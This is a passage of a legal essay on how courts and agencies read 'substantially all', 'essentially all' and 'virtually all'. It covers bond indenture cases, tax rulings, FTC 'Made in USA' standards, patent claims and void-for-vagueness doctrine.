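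The meaning of the phrase remains unsettled. In a commentary on the recent trade agreement between the European Union and India, WITA, a Washington trade-policy association, called it a stretch to say that the agreement covers substantially all trade, but expected no answer from the WTO's dispute system. World Commerce Review's *A plan to revitalise the WTO* recounts that the March 2026 ministerial conference ended without agreement on reform, so a reform of the dispute system does not look close. Countries that leave out farming therefore run little risk of losing a case, even if their legal argument is weak.

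### The last sale in a liquidation

Courts have given clearer answers about acting in stages, mostly in disputes over bonds. A company that issues bonds signs an indenture, a contract that sets out what it owes the bondholders. A standard clause lets the company pass the debt to a buyer that acquires "all or substantially all" of its assets. If the company liquidates without such a buyer, it must pay the debt itself.

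UV Industries owed or had guaranteed about $123 million of bonds, at interest rates between 5⅜% and 9¼%. Rates had since risen, so the old debt was cheap for whoever owed it, and the bondholders wanted their money back. On March 26, 1979, UV's shareholders approved a plan to sell the whole company in pieces within a year. The table shows each part's share of UV's 1978 total.

| Part of UV | Revenue | Operating profit | Book value of assets | Who received it in 1979 |
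|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment (Federal Pacific Electric) | 60% | 81% | 44% | A subsidiary of Reliance Electric, in March, for $345 million |
| Oil and gas | 2% | 6% | 5% | Mostly Tenneco, in October, for $135 million |
| Brass, copper and mining | 38% | 13% | 34% | Sharon Steel, in November |
| Cash and other liquid assets | none | none | 17% | Sharon Steel, in November |

UV paid its shareholders $18 a share in April. In November, Sharon Steel bought everything UV still had, including $322 million in cash or its equivalent, much of it from the earlier sales. Sharon Steel paid $107 million in cash and the rest in its own bonds, and agreed to take over UV's debt. UV announced that it no longer owed the bondholders anything.

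Sharon argued that it had bought "all" of UV's assets because it had bought everything UV owned on November 26. In *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank*, the federal appeals judge Winter (1982) answered that if the cash from earlier sales counted as UV's assets, then so did the cash that Sharon paid, so UV still had assets after the sale. That reply is clever but not very strong, because it would mean that a company could never sell all of its assets for cash.

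Winter's argument from purpose is better. The clause lets borrowers sell a business without first paying off its bonds, but it also protects lenders, who decided to lend based on particular assets and what those assets could earn. On Sharon's reading, a company could sell its best businesses one by one, pay the proceeds to shareholders as far as the indenture allowed, and transfer the debt to whoever bought the remainder. The final sale might be little more than an exchange of cash for cash. Winter calculated that 23% of what Sharon paid was such an exchange.

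Winter held that a company in liquidation can pass on its debt only if a single buyer receives all or substantially all of what the company owned when it decided on the plan. Sharon had bought 100% of the assets UV held in November, but only 51% of those it held in March. Winter did not think the question was "even close", so he did not choose a measure or a threshold. The year before, in *Katz*, a Delaware judge had found that 51% was enough. UV had to repay the bonds, with the premium for early repayment.

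The date of the plan matters because UV sold Federal three days after the shareholders approved the plan. If a court had left Federal and its sale price out of the base, the original assets that went to Sharon would have been 51 of the remaining 56 percentage points, or about 91%. A company could not safely rely on that exclusion, because a court could look for an earlier date. In January, UV's board had announced that it intended to liquidate, but the bondholders' representatives did not ask for a date before March 26, so Winter used that date.

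Sharon also asked why a company should be free to sell the same businesses in the ordinary course and then pass on its debt with the rest. Winter replied that directors who are not liquidating sell a business because they expect the sale to strengthen the company. In a liquidation, they may sell quickly and at low prices to reduce the shareholders' taxes. UV had to finish liquidating within twelve months for tax reasons.

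### Seven years of distributions

Liberty Media's bondholders made the opposite argument from UV's. They wanted a court to find that the company was disposing of "substantially all" of its assets, which its indenture allowed only if the recipient took over the debt. Liberty had about $4.2 billion of bonds outstanding in 2010. Since 2004 it had put several businesses into new companies and distributed the shares to its shareholders, and it planned to do so again.

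| Distribution | Main assets | Book value | Share of Liberty's assets in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | International cable companies | $11.8 billion | 19% |
| 2005 | Stake in the Discovery channel | $5.8 billion | 10% |
| 2009 | Stake in the satellite broadcaster DirecTV | $14.2 billion | 23% |
| Proposed in 2010 | Starz, the Atlanta Braves and a stake in Sirius XM | $9.1 billion | 15% |

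Nobody claimed that the last distribution alone was substantially all of Liberty's assets. The four distributions total 67%. That figure is rough because it includes property that was not in the 2004 base. Liberty did not agree to acquire its main stake in DirecTV until late 2006.

The bank representing the bondholders had some good evidence of a plan. Liberty's chairman, John Malone, had called the first distribution "the first shoe to drop" and a model to follow. Liberty's management told shareholders that its strategy was "disaggregating businesses by distributing them". In 2009 Liberty held back Starz and some cash to reassure bondholders, and the bank took this as a sign that the company knew it was near the limit.

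The trial judge found a separate business reason for each completed distribution. The cable companies needed to borrow heavily to expand. Liberty's partners in Discovery would neither give it control nor agree to sell. DirecTV's charter prevented Liberty from owning more than half of the company unless Liberty offered to buy all of it, and by late 2008 Liberty could not raise the money. Liberty kept buying businesses throughout. Its strategy was to own companies it could control and find another use for the rest.

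The Delaware Supreme Court agreed that the four distributions should not count as one. Holland (2011), in *The Bank of New York Mellon Trust Company v. Liberty Media Corporation*, followed Winter's distinction between an "overall scheme to liquidate" and transactions that each stand on their own merits. The bank argued that the indenture's mention of a "series of transactions" made the clause broader. Holland thought the words came from drafting advice lawyers published after *Sharon Steel* and only confirmed Winter's rule.

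The trial judge had also used the step-transaction doctrine, which treats linked steps as a single transaction. Courts apply it through three alternative tests:

- Under the end result test, steps count as one if they were prearranged parts of a single transaction, aimed from the outset at the final result.
- Under the interdependence test, they count as one if any step would have been pointless without the others.
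- Under the binding-commitment test, they count as one only if the parties were already bound to take the later steps when they took the first.

Liberty's distributions met none of the three tests. UV's sales show why the choice of test could matter in another case. In March 1979 UV had no contract with Sharon, so the binding-commitment test would have kept the sales separate. The interdependence test might have done so too, since UV's board had announced the sale of Federal a month before it announced the liquidation. Only the end result test would clearly have combined them. Holland did not decide whether New York, whose law governed Liberty's bonds, would adopt any of the three tests, or whether 67% would have been substantially all of Liberty's assets.

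The seven years between the first step and the last do not settle whether the steps should be counted together. Holland cited a 1944 case in which a court combined transfers of subsidiaries over three years because they were "parts of a single scheme". The bondholders' main difficulty was that a strategy of breaking off businesses is not a plan to empty the company of its assets. The distinction is fair to a company that is also buying businesses, though it depends heavily on how a trial judge reads the executives' intentions.

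### When the cash moves too

A plan carried out in stages can still meet a "substantially all" requirement. In Rev. Rul. 88-48, the IRS considered a company with a retail hardware business and a wholesale plumbing supply business, each making up half of its assets. Another hardware company wanted to acquire it without the plumbing business. Under a single plan, the target first sold the plumbing business to unrelated buyers for cash. It then transferred the hardware business and all the cash to the acquirer in return for voting stock, distributed the stock to its shareholders and closed.

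The IRS ruled that the acquirer had received "substantially all of the properties", so the takeover could be tax-free. It acknowledged that the earlier sale of the plumbing business had kept the acquirer from getting substantially all of the target's historic business assets. But it found that the deal did not divide the company, because neither the target nor its shareholders kept any of the cash, and the shareholders kept no interest in that business.

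If the target was worth $10 million, the acquirer received a $5 million business and $5 million in cash. If the target had first paid the cash to its shareholders, the acquirer would have received half of the original value, below both the 90% and 70% thresholds in the IRS's guideline.

Winter treated cash the opposite way. UV also handed over cash from its earlier sales, but he left it out when he calculated the 51%. The difference makes sense given the purpose of each rule. Bondholders rely on a business that can earn the money to repay them, and cash from selling that business is a poor substitute if the owners can soon spend it or pay it out. The tax rule depends on whether the old company's owners have split it up, which they haven't if everything goes to the acquirer in one form or another.

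The acquirer does not have to keep what it receives for long. *The "Substantially All" Requirement* (The Tax Adviser, 2008) calls "substantially all" "only a momentary concept" under regulations that generally apply from October 2007. The acquirer's corporate group may sell some of the assets to unrelated buyers right after the takeover, even as part of the same plan, but it must either continue the target's historic business or keep using a significant portion of the target's historic business assets. In one of the regulations' examples, a third of those assets is enough.

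A buyer may therefore need to receive 90% of a company's net assets to be sure of tax-free treatment, yet be able to sell two-thirds of the business assets afterward. This follows from the same purpose, because an acquirer that sells property to a stranger does not divide the target among its old owners. The regulations are stricter when the property might go back to those owners. The acquirer may not distribute the assets to certain former shareholders of the target, or distribute so much that the target has in effect liquidated. If it stays within these limits, the regulations bar the IRS from combining the later transfers with the takeover and treating the whole as a different kind of transaction.

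### What separates planning from evasion

When steps are part of a plan, a court looks at them together, and whether the combined result is allowed depends on what the law was protecting. UV and the hardware company both had deliberate plans, but only UV's sales failed. UV's plan left the bondholders with a claim on a different company, without most of the business they had lent to. The hardware company's plan did not leave the owners holding part of the company, the outcome the tax rule was meant to prevent.

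Without a plan, courts usually judge each step separately, even if the total is large. The same is probably true for shareholder votes in Delaware. Holland cited *Bacine*, the dispute over City Investing's sale of three subsidiaries, among the cases that declined to combine transactions. If Hollinger International's directors had intended from the start to sell the Telegraph and then the Chicago papers, the shareholders would have had a strong claim to a vote, because each sale would have been around half of the company but together they would have been nearly all of it.

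One objection is that this rewards companies that avoid writing down their plans. A court can still infer a plan from the timing of the sales and where the money goes, but the bank's failure against Liberty shows how hard that can be. But adding up every past sale would be worse. A company that replaced all its businesses over twenty years would have sold "substantially all" of its original assets, even if it had grown the whole time.

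Lenders who want more protection can ask for it. Long before Liberty issued its bonds, a model clause was available to restrict transfers of "any substantial part" of a company's assets. It required the board to consider each transfer together with all earlier ones and judge whether the company could still pay its debts. Liberty's indenture did not include that clause, and Holland refused to read its protection into the words "substantially all".

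## Are "essentially all" and "virtually all" read more strictly than "substantially all"?

Like Liberty's lenders, a legislature can choose its words, and it might expect "essentially all" or "virtually all" to require more than "substantially all". Courts and agencies have said a lot about some of these phrases but very little about others.

Courts and agencies have interpreted "substantially all" through decades of tax cases, Delaware's two-part test, and percentages in federal regulations. There appears to be no leading decision on how much "essentially all" requires, and no major statute known for using it. The phrase may well appear in individual regulations and contracts, but a judge interpreting it in a new statute would probably have to reason from similar wording.

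The closest authority is the Telegraph case, where Strine equated "substantially all" with "essentially everything". One dictionary he cited gave both "considerably" and "essentially" as equivalents of "substantially". "Essentially" is much stricter, since a company can sell considerably more than half of its assets without selling essentially everything. Strine chose "essentially", which fits better with "all". He was interpreting Delaware's phrase, though, and the Telegraph Group was too small a part of its parent for the case to show where "essentially everything" begins. His opinion supports treating the two phrases as equivalent but doesn't establish how much either one lets a party leave out.

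### "All or virtually all" made in the United States

Much more law exists on "virtually all", most of it about "Made in USA" labels. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency that polices deceptive advertising, allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if "all or virtually all" of the product was made in the country. The statute requires such labels to be consistent with the FTC's decisions but does not itself use the phrase. The FTC's *Made in USA Labeling Rule* (2021) made the standard from those decisions binding, with civil penalties. Under the rule, a product's final assembly and all its significant processing must take place in the United States, and all or virtually all of its ingredients or components must come from there.

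The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on U.S. Origin Claims* (1997) says a product with an unqualified "Made in USA" label should contain only a "de minimis, or negligible" amount of foreign content, but it sets no percentage. Officials start with the foreign share of manufacturing costs, meaning materials, direct labour and overhead. They also consider how many steps separate a foreign input from the finished product, and what buyers of that kind of product expect.

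A manufacturer cannot treat a component as American just because an American firm supplied it. Suppose a company builds lawn mowers in the United States using engines that its supplier also assembles there, and the engines make up half of its costs. If foreign parts account for 60% of each engine's cost, at least 30% of the mower's cost is foreign, and the mower cannot carry the label.

The FTC's other examples show how much depends on the kind of product.

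| Product | Imported input | Is "Made in USA" likely to be acceptable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock radio | Petroleum used to make the plastic case | Yes | It is a minor input, several steps back |
| Computer | Steel in the frame of a disk drive | Yes | Buyers care about the drive, not its steel |
| Vanilla ice cream | Vanilla beans | Yes | Buyers know that the beans don't grow in the United States |
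| Ground coffee | Coffee beans | No | The beans are the essence of the product |
| Gold ring | Gold | No | It is valuable and only one step back |
| Watch | The movement (the mechanism that keeps time) | No | Buyers may care where it comes from, even if it is cheap |

The FTC refused to adopt a percentage in 2021 mainly because a cost threshold could allow labels that mislead the people who rely on them. Its example was a watch with an imported movement, which often costs little compared with the rest of the watch.

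Cost is also an unreliable measure because wages differ between countries. Suppose a company does $20 of work on a tool in the United States and adds one foreign part. If the part comes from Germany and costs $5, the tool is 20% foreign. If an identical part comes from China and costs $1, the tool is less than 5% foreign, although the company has done the same work. With a 5% limit, the company could earn the label by switching to a cheaper foreign supplier.

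As the FTC describes California law, a manufacturer may call a product "Made in USA" if foreign articles, units or parts make up no more than 5% of its final wholesale value. Some businesses asked the FTC to adopt the same rule, and others proposed thresholds of 70% or just over 50% American content. Two supplement industry representatives wanted a 10% allowance for foreign inactive ingredients only, arguing that buyers care less about those. The FTC rejected all of these proposals.

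California also measures imported content against the product's wholesale value, while the FTC starts with manufacturing cost. Suppose a product sells wholesale for $100, costs $60 to manufacture and contains a $5 imported part. The part is 5% of the wholesale value, which is within California's limit, but more than 8% of the manufacturing cost. A watchmaker could also meet the 5% limit with a cheap imported movement and still mislead buyers in the FTC's view.

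In April 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with TouchTunes, which had advertised its electronic dartboards as "Made in the USA". The company did the final assembly in the United States, but according to the FTC's complaint many components came from abroad, including computer chips, cameras and flat screens. The FTC stressed that some of these were essential to how the dartboards work, and its announcement gave no percentage. TouchTunes agreed to pay $625,000 towards compensating customers, then the largest such sum in a case under the labelling rule.

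Another seller, Oak Street, claimed that it made its shoes in the United States "from heel-to-toe". The FTC alleged that the upper parts of some shoes came from the Dominican Republic and the outsoles from Brazil, and that a Dominican factory had finished some of them. Oak Street agreed to pay $75,000.

These cases do little to show how much foreign content still counts as "negligible." The upper and the sole are clearly more than a negligible part of a shoe, and because the companies settled, no judge had to decide how much the standard allows.

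### When the FTC tried "substantially all"

In May 1997 the FTC proposed replacing "all or virtually all" with "substantially all". Agencies rarely weigh two such phrases against each other for the same purpose, so this proposal is the best available evidence on whether their meanings differ.

The proposal had two safe harbours, both of which required the product's last "substantial transformation", the step that turns inputs into a new and different article, to take place in the United States. The first also required American costs to make up 75% of the total. The second had no cost requirement, but it required every significant input to have undergone its own last substantial transformation in the United States.

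These conditions were much looser than the old standard. The FTC's *Examples of Applications* included a lawn mower whose engine was 40% foreign by cost. The mower could have carried the label because it was 80% American overall, although few people would call the other 20% negligible. A tape recorder could also have carried the label, even if American workers had built its main subassemblies mostly from imported components. The car workers' union objected that a product could pass the second safe harbour even when imported components made up 80% or 90% of its value.

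The FTC received 1,057 written comments, and the vast majority of individual consumers who commented opposed the change. More than 200 members of the House of Representatives sponsored a resolution against it, including at least 13 who had earlier asked the FTC to lower the standard. In December the FTC dropped the proposal and kept "all or virtually all".

The episode suggests that ordinary readers think "substantially all" demands less. But most commenters were reacting to the whole package, and much of its looseness came from the safe harbours. The FTC had meant "substantially all" to be a high threshold, but said that commenters saw it as a weaker standard than that.

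The percentages attached to "virtually all" and "substantially all" also overlap. Sixteen state attorneys general generally supported "all or virtually all" and recommended a minimum of 90% American content. The IRS's takeover guideline, which interprets "substantially all", uses the same percentage for net assets.

### What buyers said

The FTC commissioned surveys to find out what "Made in USA" means to buyers. In a 1995 survey, researchers described products whose American share of costs ranged from 10% to 90%, and asked participants whether they agreed with a "Made in USA" label on each. The researchers told some participants that the product was assembled in the United States, told others that it was assembled abroad, and told the rest nothing about assembly.

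When the product was assembled in the United States, 67% of participants accepted the label if 70% of the costs were American, and 75% accepted it if 90% were. Even when only 10% of the costs were American, 20% accepted it. Many people seem to have cared more about where the product was assembled than about the American share of its costs.

The FTC got stricter answers from an open question in a 1991 survey. It asked how much of a product with the label was made in the United States, and about 77% of participants said all or almost all of it. But when the FTC asked what they had in mind, 14% said only labour and 9% said only parts. These people could agree on "almost all" but disagree about whether to count labour or parts.

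The FTC concluded that no single standard would match everyone's view of what "Made in America" means. In May it had thought the surveys consistent with "substantially all", but in December it found them equally consistent with "all or virtually all". By 2021 it had one more survey, conducted in 2013 and submitted by a company called Richline. In it, 57% of Americans agreed that "Made in America" means that every part of a product originated in the country.

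These surveys are useful evidence about a label, but they cannot establish what "virtually all" means in a statute, because nobody asked the participants what share they would attach to "virtually all", "essentially all" or "substantially all", or whether they saw any difference between them. Researchers who asked those questions would also have to specify what the share is a share of, because people may be stricter about the parts of a watch than about the assets of a company.

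### "Essentially" and "substantially" in patents

Patent law gives more guidance on the word "essentially". A patent ends with numbered claims that define what its owner can stop others from making, using or selling. The claims must be definite enough for competitors to tell what to avoid. Inventors still use words like "essentially" and "substantially" in them, because a rival could easily get around a claim that covered only exact matches.

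The best-known case on "essentially" is about zeolites, porous minerals that refineries use to break heavy oil into petrol. Earlier methods of making them needed an alkali metal such as sodium, which the manufacturer then had to remove for some uses. Three inventors found a way to make zeolites without one, and claimed a process using ingredients "essentially free of alkali metal". They could not claim ingredients with none, because industrial chemicals always contain traces of sodium. One suitable ingredient contained about 4 parts per million of sodium oxide, while the older process used at least 3,819 parts per million of alkali metal.

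The Patent Office rejected the claim as indefinite and challenged the inventors to say where the line fell between 4 and 3,819. In *In re Laszlo Marosi, Joachim Stabenow, and Matthias Schwarzmann*, Miller (1983) held for the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, that this demand was impractical. The invention did not depend on a number, and a skilled chemist who read the application would distinguish unavoidable impurities from an ingredient that the process needs. The inventors won on their process but not on the zeolite itself, because the older method could also produce a zeolite with no alkali metal once the manufacturer removed the metal.

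A percentage would have been misleading here. A mixture with 3,819 parts per million of alkali metal is more than 99.6% free of it, which sounds "essentially free" by ordinary standards. It fell outside the claim because the small remainder made the older process work. "Essentially" therefore set a very high threshold in this case, but only because of what it described.

Gajarsa (2005) took a similar approach to "substantially" in *Playtex Products, Inc. v. Procter & Gamble Company*. Playtex had patented a tampon applicator with two "substantially flattened surfaces" that gave the user a better grip. Procter & Gamble sold a nearly identical applicator with a continuously curved grip, which it had designed to avoid the patent. The trial judge relied on an engineering professor, who said the phrase meant flat within a manufacturing tolerance. An industry standard set that tolerance at 0.305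 millimetres either way for the type of plastic involved. The judge ruled for Procter & Gamble.

The Federal Circuit rejected that reading. No plastic surface is perfectly flat, so a manufacturer would call any surface within the tolerance flat, and the judge's definition had made "substantially" redundant. Gajarsa wrote that "substantial" implies "approximate" rather than "perfect". Flattening a curved surface can mean making it completely flat or just flatter than before, and Playtex had claimed both. The point at which a grip stops being "substantially flattened" and becomes "generally cylindrical", like older applicators, was a question of fact. Gajarsa added that a court cannot narrow an inventor's claim just because that question is difficult.

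The Supreme Court has since made the test for definiteness stricter, in *Nautilus v. Biosig* (2014). A claim, read together with the rest of the patent and its history at the Patent Office, must tell skilled readers with reasonable certainty what the invention covers. Words of approximation can still pass this test, but they don't always. The law firm Foley & Lardner describes a later case about treating poultry in water that contains peracetic acid. The claim required raising the water's pH to "about 7.6 to about 10". The trial court found the "about" limits indefinite, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

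A number is therefore neither necessary nor always enough. The zeolite claim had no number, but the application explained why traces of sodium would remain, so readers could judge how much the claim allowed. The claim would probably satisfy the newer test for the same reason.

Disputes about "essentially" can also be about the base. The law firm Finnegan describes a patent dispute over which substances counted as antioxidants, rather than how small an amount "essentially" allows. The inventor, Devlin, claimed a product that included folic acid and vitamins B6 and B12 but was "essentially free of anti-oxidants". Other researchers regarded those vitamins as antioxidants. Devlin told the Patent Office that his use of the word excluded them, and the office withdrew its objection that the claim was indefinite. The Federal Circuit later treated what he had said about vitamin B6 as evidence of what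 the claim meant.

Patent cases are only a rough guide to reading statutes. Patents are written for specialists and must describe the invention in detail, whereas a statute may not explain its words. "Substantially flattened" also describes a shape, so applying it doesn't require counting parts of a whole.

### Different thresholds or synonyms?

The argument for different thresholds is strongest when two of these phrases appear in the same statute. Courts usually presume that a legislature means something different when it changes its wording. If one section covered "substantially all" of a company's assets and the next covered "essentially all" of its records, a judge might well require a larger share of the records. The FTC's experience in 1997 also suggests that the public sees "virtually all" as stricter than "substantially all".

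The presumption that different terms have different meanings is much weaker across statutes than within one, as is the presumption that a term keeps one meaning. A drafter who writes "essentially all" may never have compared it with "substantially all". A court would need some evidence of a deliberate choice, such as an earlier draft with the other phrase or a committee report explaining the change.

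Good evidence also suggests that judges and officials treat words of this kind as interchangeable. For decades the FTC described its standard as "wholly domestic", and in 1994 it began to say "all or virtually all". It regarded both as the same rule, although "wholly" is literally stricter. In the zeolite case, Miller relied on a 1975 decision about a chemical that had to "substantially increase" the efficiency of extracting copper. The Patent Office had asked in that earlier case whether this meant 3%, 30% or 300%, and the court had found the question beside the point. Miller applied the same reasoning to "essentially" without suggesting that the change of word mattered. Gajarsa likewise grouped "generally" with "substantially" as terms of approximation.

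The second argument is more convincing, because the purpose of each rule explains most of the differences in strictness. The FTC tolerates very little foreign content because people who pay extra for American goods may care if even a cheap part is foreign. The Treasury accepted 70% for property in opportunity zones because it feared that a stricter test would discourage investment. Both agencies would have had these reasons even if each had used the other's phrase.

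The choice of phrase could still matter because of precedent. A lawyer who wants a low threshold for "substantially all" can cite the two-thirds rule in health law or the 51% figure in *Katz*. "Essentially all" has no such precedents, and few people would use it to mean two-thirds. A judge would therefore probably find it easier to reject a low figure for "essentially all", though no court has adopted such a rule.

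"Essentially" can mean "very nearly" or "in essence". On the second reading, a court might find that a party had "essentially all" of something once it had every important part, even if many minor parts were missing. The same reading could make the phrase harder to satisfy when the missing part is small but crucial, like the alkali metal in the older zeolite process. "Virtually" doesn't have this double meaning, so "virtually all" seems to call for a simple count, though the FTC's treatment of watches shows that officials may still ask how important the missing part is.

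## Can such a phrase support criminal penalties?

A company that misjudges "virtually all" on a label may have to pay a civil penalty, and one that misjudges "substantially all" may owe tax or have its sale cancelled by a judge. Nobody in those disputes risked prison over the phrase. If a statute makes prison the penalty, its wording must be clear enough to satisfy the constitution. Judges also ask what the defendant knew, and they may resolve any remaining doubt about the statute in the defendant's favour.

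In a criminal case, the burden of proof would also fall on the prosecution. The shipyard lost its research credit because it could not prove what share of its work was experimental. A prosecutor would have to prove the relevant share beyond a reasonable doubt, so records as poor as the shipyard's would usually help the defendant.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the Fourteenth Amendment puts the same limit on the states. Under this guarantee, a court can hold a law void for vagueness. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025) describes two concerns behind the doctrine. Ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law prohibits, and police, prosecutors and juries must have enough guidance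 that they cannot just follow their own preferences. The Supreme Court has called the second concern more important. For example, it struck down a requirement that people stopped by the police show "credible and reliable" identification, because the law let the officer decide what was good enough.

"Substantially all" is less open-ended than that. Two judges may disagree about whether 80% is enough, but they will agree that 90% comes closer and that 10% does not qualify. The Constitution does not require a number, just as patent law did not require one from the inventors of the zeolite process. Courts also strongly presume that an act of Congress is valid, and the Supreme Court has told them to read a statute narrowly where that would cure the vagueness.

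### A looser test for businesses

The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to have a licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The licence cost $150, the shop had to record each buyer's name and address, and a violation carried a fine of $10 to $500 a day. A shop called Flipside sold pipes, rolling papers and "roach clips", which hold the end of a marijuana cigarette. Its owner asked which items the ordinance covered, and the village attorney advised him to clear one section of the store. He did, and Flipside then sued before the village had enforced the ordinance against it.

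In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an ordinance challenged as vague. Justice Marshall explained that the Constitution permits more vagueness in economic regulation, partly because businesses have to plan carefully, can be expected to read the relevant law, and can often ask officials what it means. Courts also allow more vagueness when the penalty is civil and when the law punishes only people who acted knowingly or intentionally. They allow less when a law threatens free speech or another constitutional right.

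The village conceded that its ordinance was "quasi-criminal", so Marshall accepted that a fairly strict test might apply. The ordinance met that test anyway, because it clearly covered some of what Flipside sold. The police chief testified that he had never seen anyone use a roach clip for anything except smoking cannabis. But the chief, the village president and the attorney who drafted the ordinance were confused about other items. Marshall left that problem for later cases and noted that the village could still issue clearer rules.

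A ban on selling "substantially all" of a company's assets would apply to people who usually have lawyers, which favours the looser test, but a prison penalty would favour the stricter one. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* criticises Marshall's framework for relying on blunt categories. That criticism is persuasive here because a criminal law about business deals falls into two categories that call for opposite treatment.

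A mental-state requirement could determine whether a court upholds criminal penalties based on such a phrase. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a criminal ban on loitering, which the city defined as remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose". The justices noted that, unlike the Hoffman Estates ordinance, Chicago's law restricted ordinary liberty and had no mental-state requirement.

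### Real conduct and imagined cases

The leading modern decision concerned Samuel Johnson, who pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after a felony conviction. The usual maximum sentence was ten years, but anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony" faced at least fifteen. That term included any felony involving "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The government counted Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony.

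Under the U.S. Supreme Court's earlier decisions, a judge could not consider what Johnson had actually done with the shotgun. The judge had to imagine the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how risky it was. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), Justice Scalia used attempted burglary to show how little guidance this gave. Judges had no clear way to decide whether, in an ordinary attempt, the homeowner chases the burglar and starts a fight or shouts from a window and scares him away. The Court had already decided four cases about the clause without finding a test that worked for other crimes.

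Scalia held that the clause was void because judges had to guess how to measure the risk and how much risk was enough. The government warned that such a ruling would endanger dozens of criminal laws with phrases like "substantial risk". Scalia replied that almost all of those laws apply to what a defendant did on a particular occasion, and that the Court did not doubt such laws in general.

Justice Kagan applied the same reasoning to a deportation law in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sessions, Attorney General v. Dimaya* (2018). James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines, had two burglary convictions. The government wanted to deport him under a definition covering felonies that "by [their] nature" involve a substantial risk of physical force. Judges had to imagine an ordinary burglary and decide whether it carried that risk, so the Court held the clause void. Kagan stressed that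 the problem was applying an imprecise threshold to an imagined crime, and that the imprecision alone would not have voided the clause.

The government had also argued for a looser test because deportation is a civil matter. Kagan and three other justices thought deportation severe enough to require the criminal standard. Justice Gorsuch, who cast the fifth vote against the law, doubted that civil laws should ever give people less notice, since many civil penalties are as harsh as criminal ones. A legislature that replaced prison with ruinous fines might therefore gain less leeway than Marshall's opinion suggests.

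These decisions are fairly favorable to a criminal statute about "substantially all" of a company's assets, because a jury would be applying an imprecise threshold to a real company and sale. Some of the measures in earlier disputes would be harder to defend. For example, critics of trade agreements wanted to count the trade that would exist without tariffs. A criminal law that did the same would make guilt depend on an economy that nobody has observed, which is much closer to Scalia's imagined burglary.

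A defendant could still cite *Johnson*. Scalia wrote that each uncertainty in the clause might have been tolerable alone, and a statute that leaves the base, measure and threshold open has several uncertainties. He also treated the courts' repeated failure to agree on a method as evidence of vagueness. The defendant could point to similar disagreement in the tax cases, where appeals courts differed on whether cash belongs in the base. Delaware's decisions would help the defendant less, because the judges at least accepted the same two-part test.

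In *Johnson*, the Court struck down the clause even though it had some easy applications. Scalia recalled that the Court had once struck down a ban on charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", although a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would plainly be unreasonable. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with Marshall's position that a business attacking a whole law must show it is vague in every application. The Congressional Research Service calls the case law on such attacks "not entirely clear".

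Most defendants, however, have to argue that the law was vague as applied to them. In *Huron v. Kisil* (Fischer, 2025), the Ohio Supreme Court held that this argument fails if the defendant's conduct clearly falls within the law. Someone who sold 99% of a company's assets would therefore have little chance, while someone who sold 75% would have a serious argument.

Drafters also cannot assume that a court will look at a defendant's actual conduct just because the case is about a current crime. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a third clause of this kind. The dissenting justices objected that this clause concerned what the defendant did during the crime charged, rather than an old conviction, but the majority read its wording as requiring courts to consider the imagined case instead of the actual conduct.

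### Rulings on "substantially"

There appears to be no leading case on whether "substantially all" is too vague for a criminal law. One likely reason is that legislatures have mostly used the phrase where the consequence is a tax bill, a vote or a contractual duty.

A few courts have ruled on "substantially" by itself. *State v. Rose*, a Kansas case, records that one court found the word too imprecise to define an offence. That court compared it to "appreciable", which a Kansas court had earlier found vague, and pointed out that a Texas agency had defined the same offence more exactly. This is weak evidence about "substantially all", because "all" adds a fixed point to measure from.

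Federal drug law has produced more useful decisions. In 1986 Congress extended its drug laws to new substances that are "substantially similar" to listed ones in chemical structure and in their effects on the nervous system. Without that law, a chemist could avoid the official lists by slightly changing a listed molecule. Delaware's legislature chose open wording for much the same reason.

### What McFadden had to know

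Stephen McFadden sold "bath salts", powders with effects similar to cocaine's, to a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, for $15 a gram. He compared them to cocaine and crystal meth. Some labels stated that the product did not contain certain illegal drugs or their "analogues", the law's term for similar substances.

The defendant in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) argued at trial that he had not known the law covered his powders. The judge told the jury to decide whether he had knowingly distributed a substance with effects substantially similar to those of a listed drug, and had intended people to consume it. The jury convicted him on nine counts. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the instruction was incomplete, because the prosecution also had to prove that he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. It sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the mistake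 had affected the verdict.

Justice Thomas described two ways to prove that knowledge. Prosecutors can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was. Or they can show that he knew which substance it was and the features that make it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the law.

McFadden had also argued that the law would be too vague unless prosecutors had to prove that he knew about those features. Thomas answered that the statute was clear about the knowledge it required. He added that a mental-state requirement reduces vagueness because it narrows what the law prohibits and limits prosecutors' discretion. Three months later the Ninth Circuit (2015) applied that reasoning to reject another dealer's vagueness challenge, because the trial court had required proof that he knew he was selling analogues.

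How much a similar requirement would help with "substantially all" depends on what the defendant must know. Suppose a statute makes it a crime to knowingly sell substantially all of a company's assets without telling its creditors, and an owner sells what she knows to be 78%. If prosecutors have to prove only that she knew the percentage, the requirement does not help her with the threshold, because she can know every fact about the sale and still be unable to tell whether 78% counts as "substantially all."

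If prosecutors must instead prove that an owner knew the sale was unlawful, she cannot complain that she had no warning. But some guilty people would escape conviction, because an owner could avoid asking a lawyer or find one willing to advise her that anything under 90% is safe.

Chief Justice Roberts raised a related objection in *McFadden*. He disagreed that knowing a drug's identity should be enough, because someone could know exactly which drug he had and still not know that it was controlled. For example, dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that some people take recreationally, but only hydrocodone is a controlled substance. The owner who knows she is selling 78% is in a similar position, and arguably a worse one, because she has no list to check.

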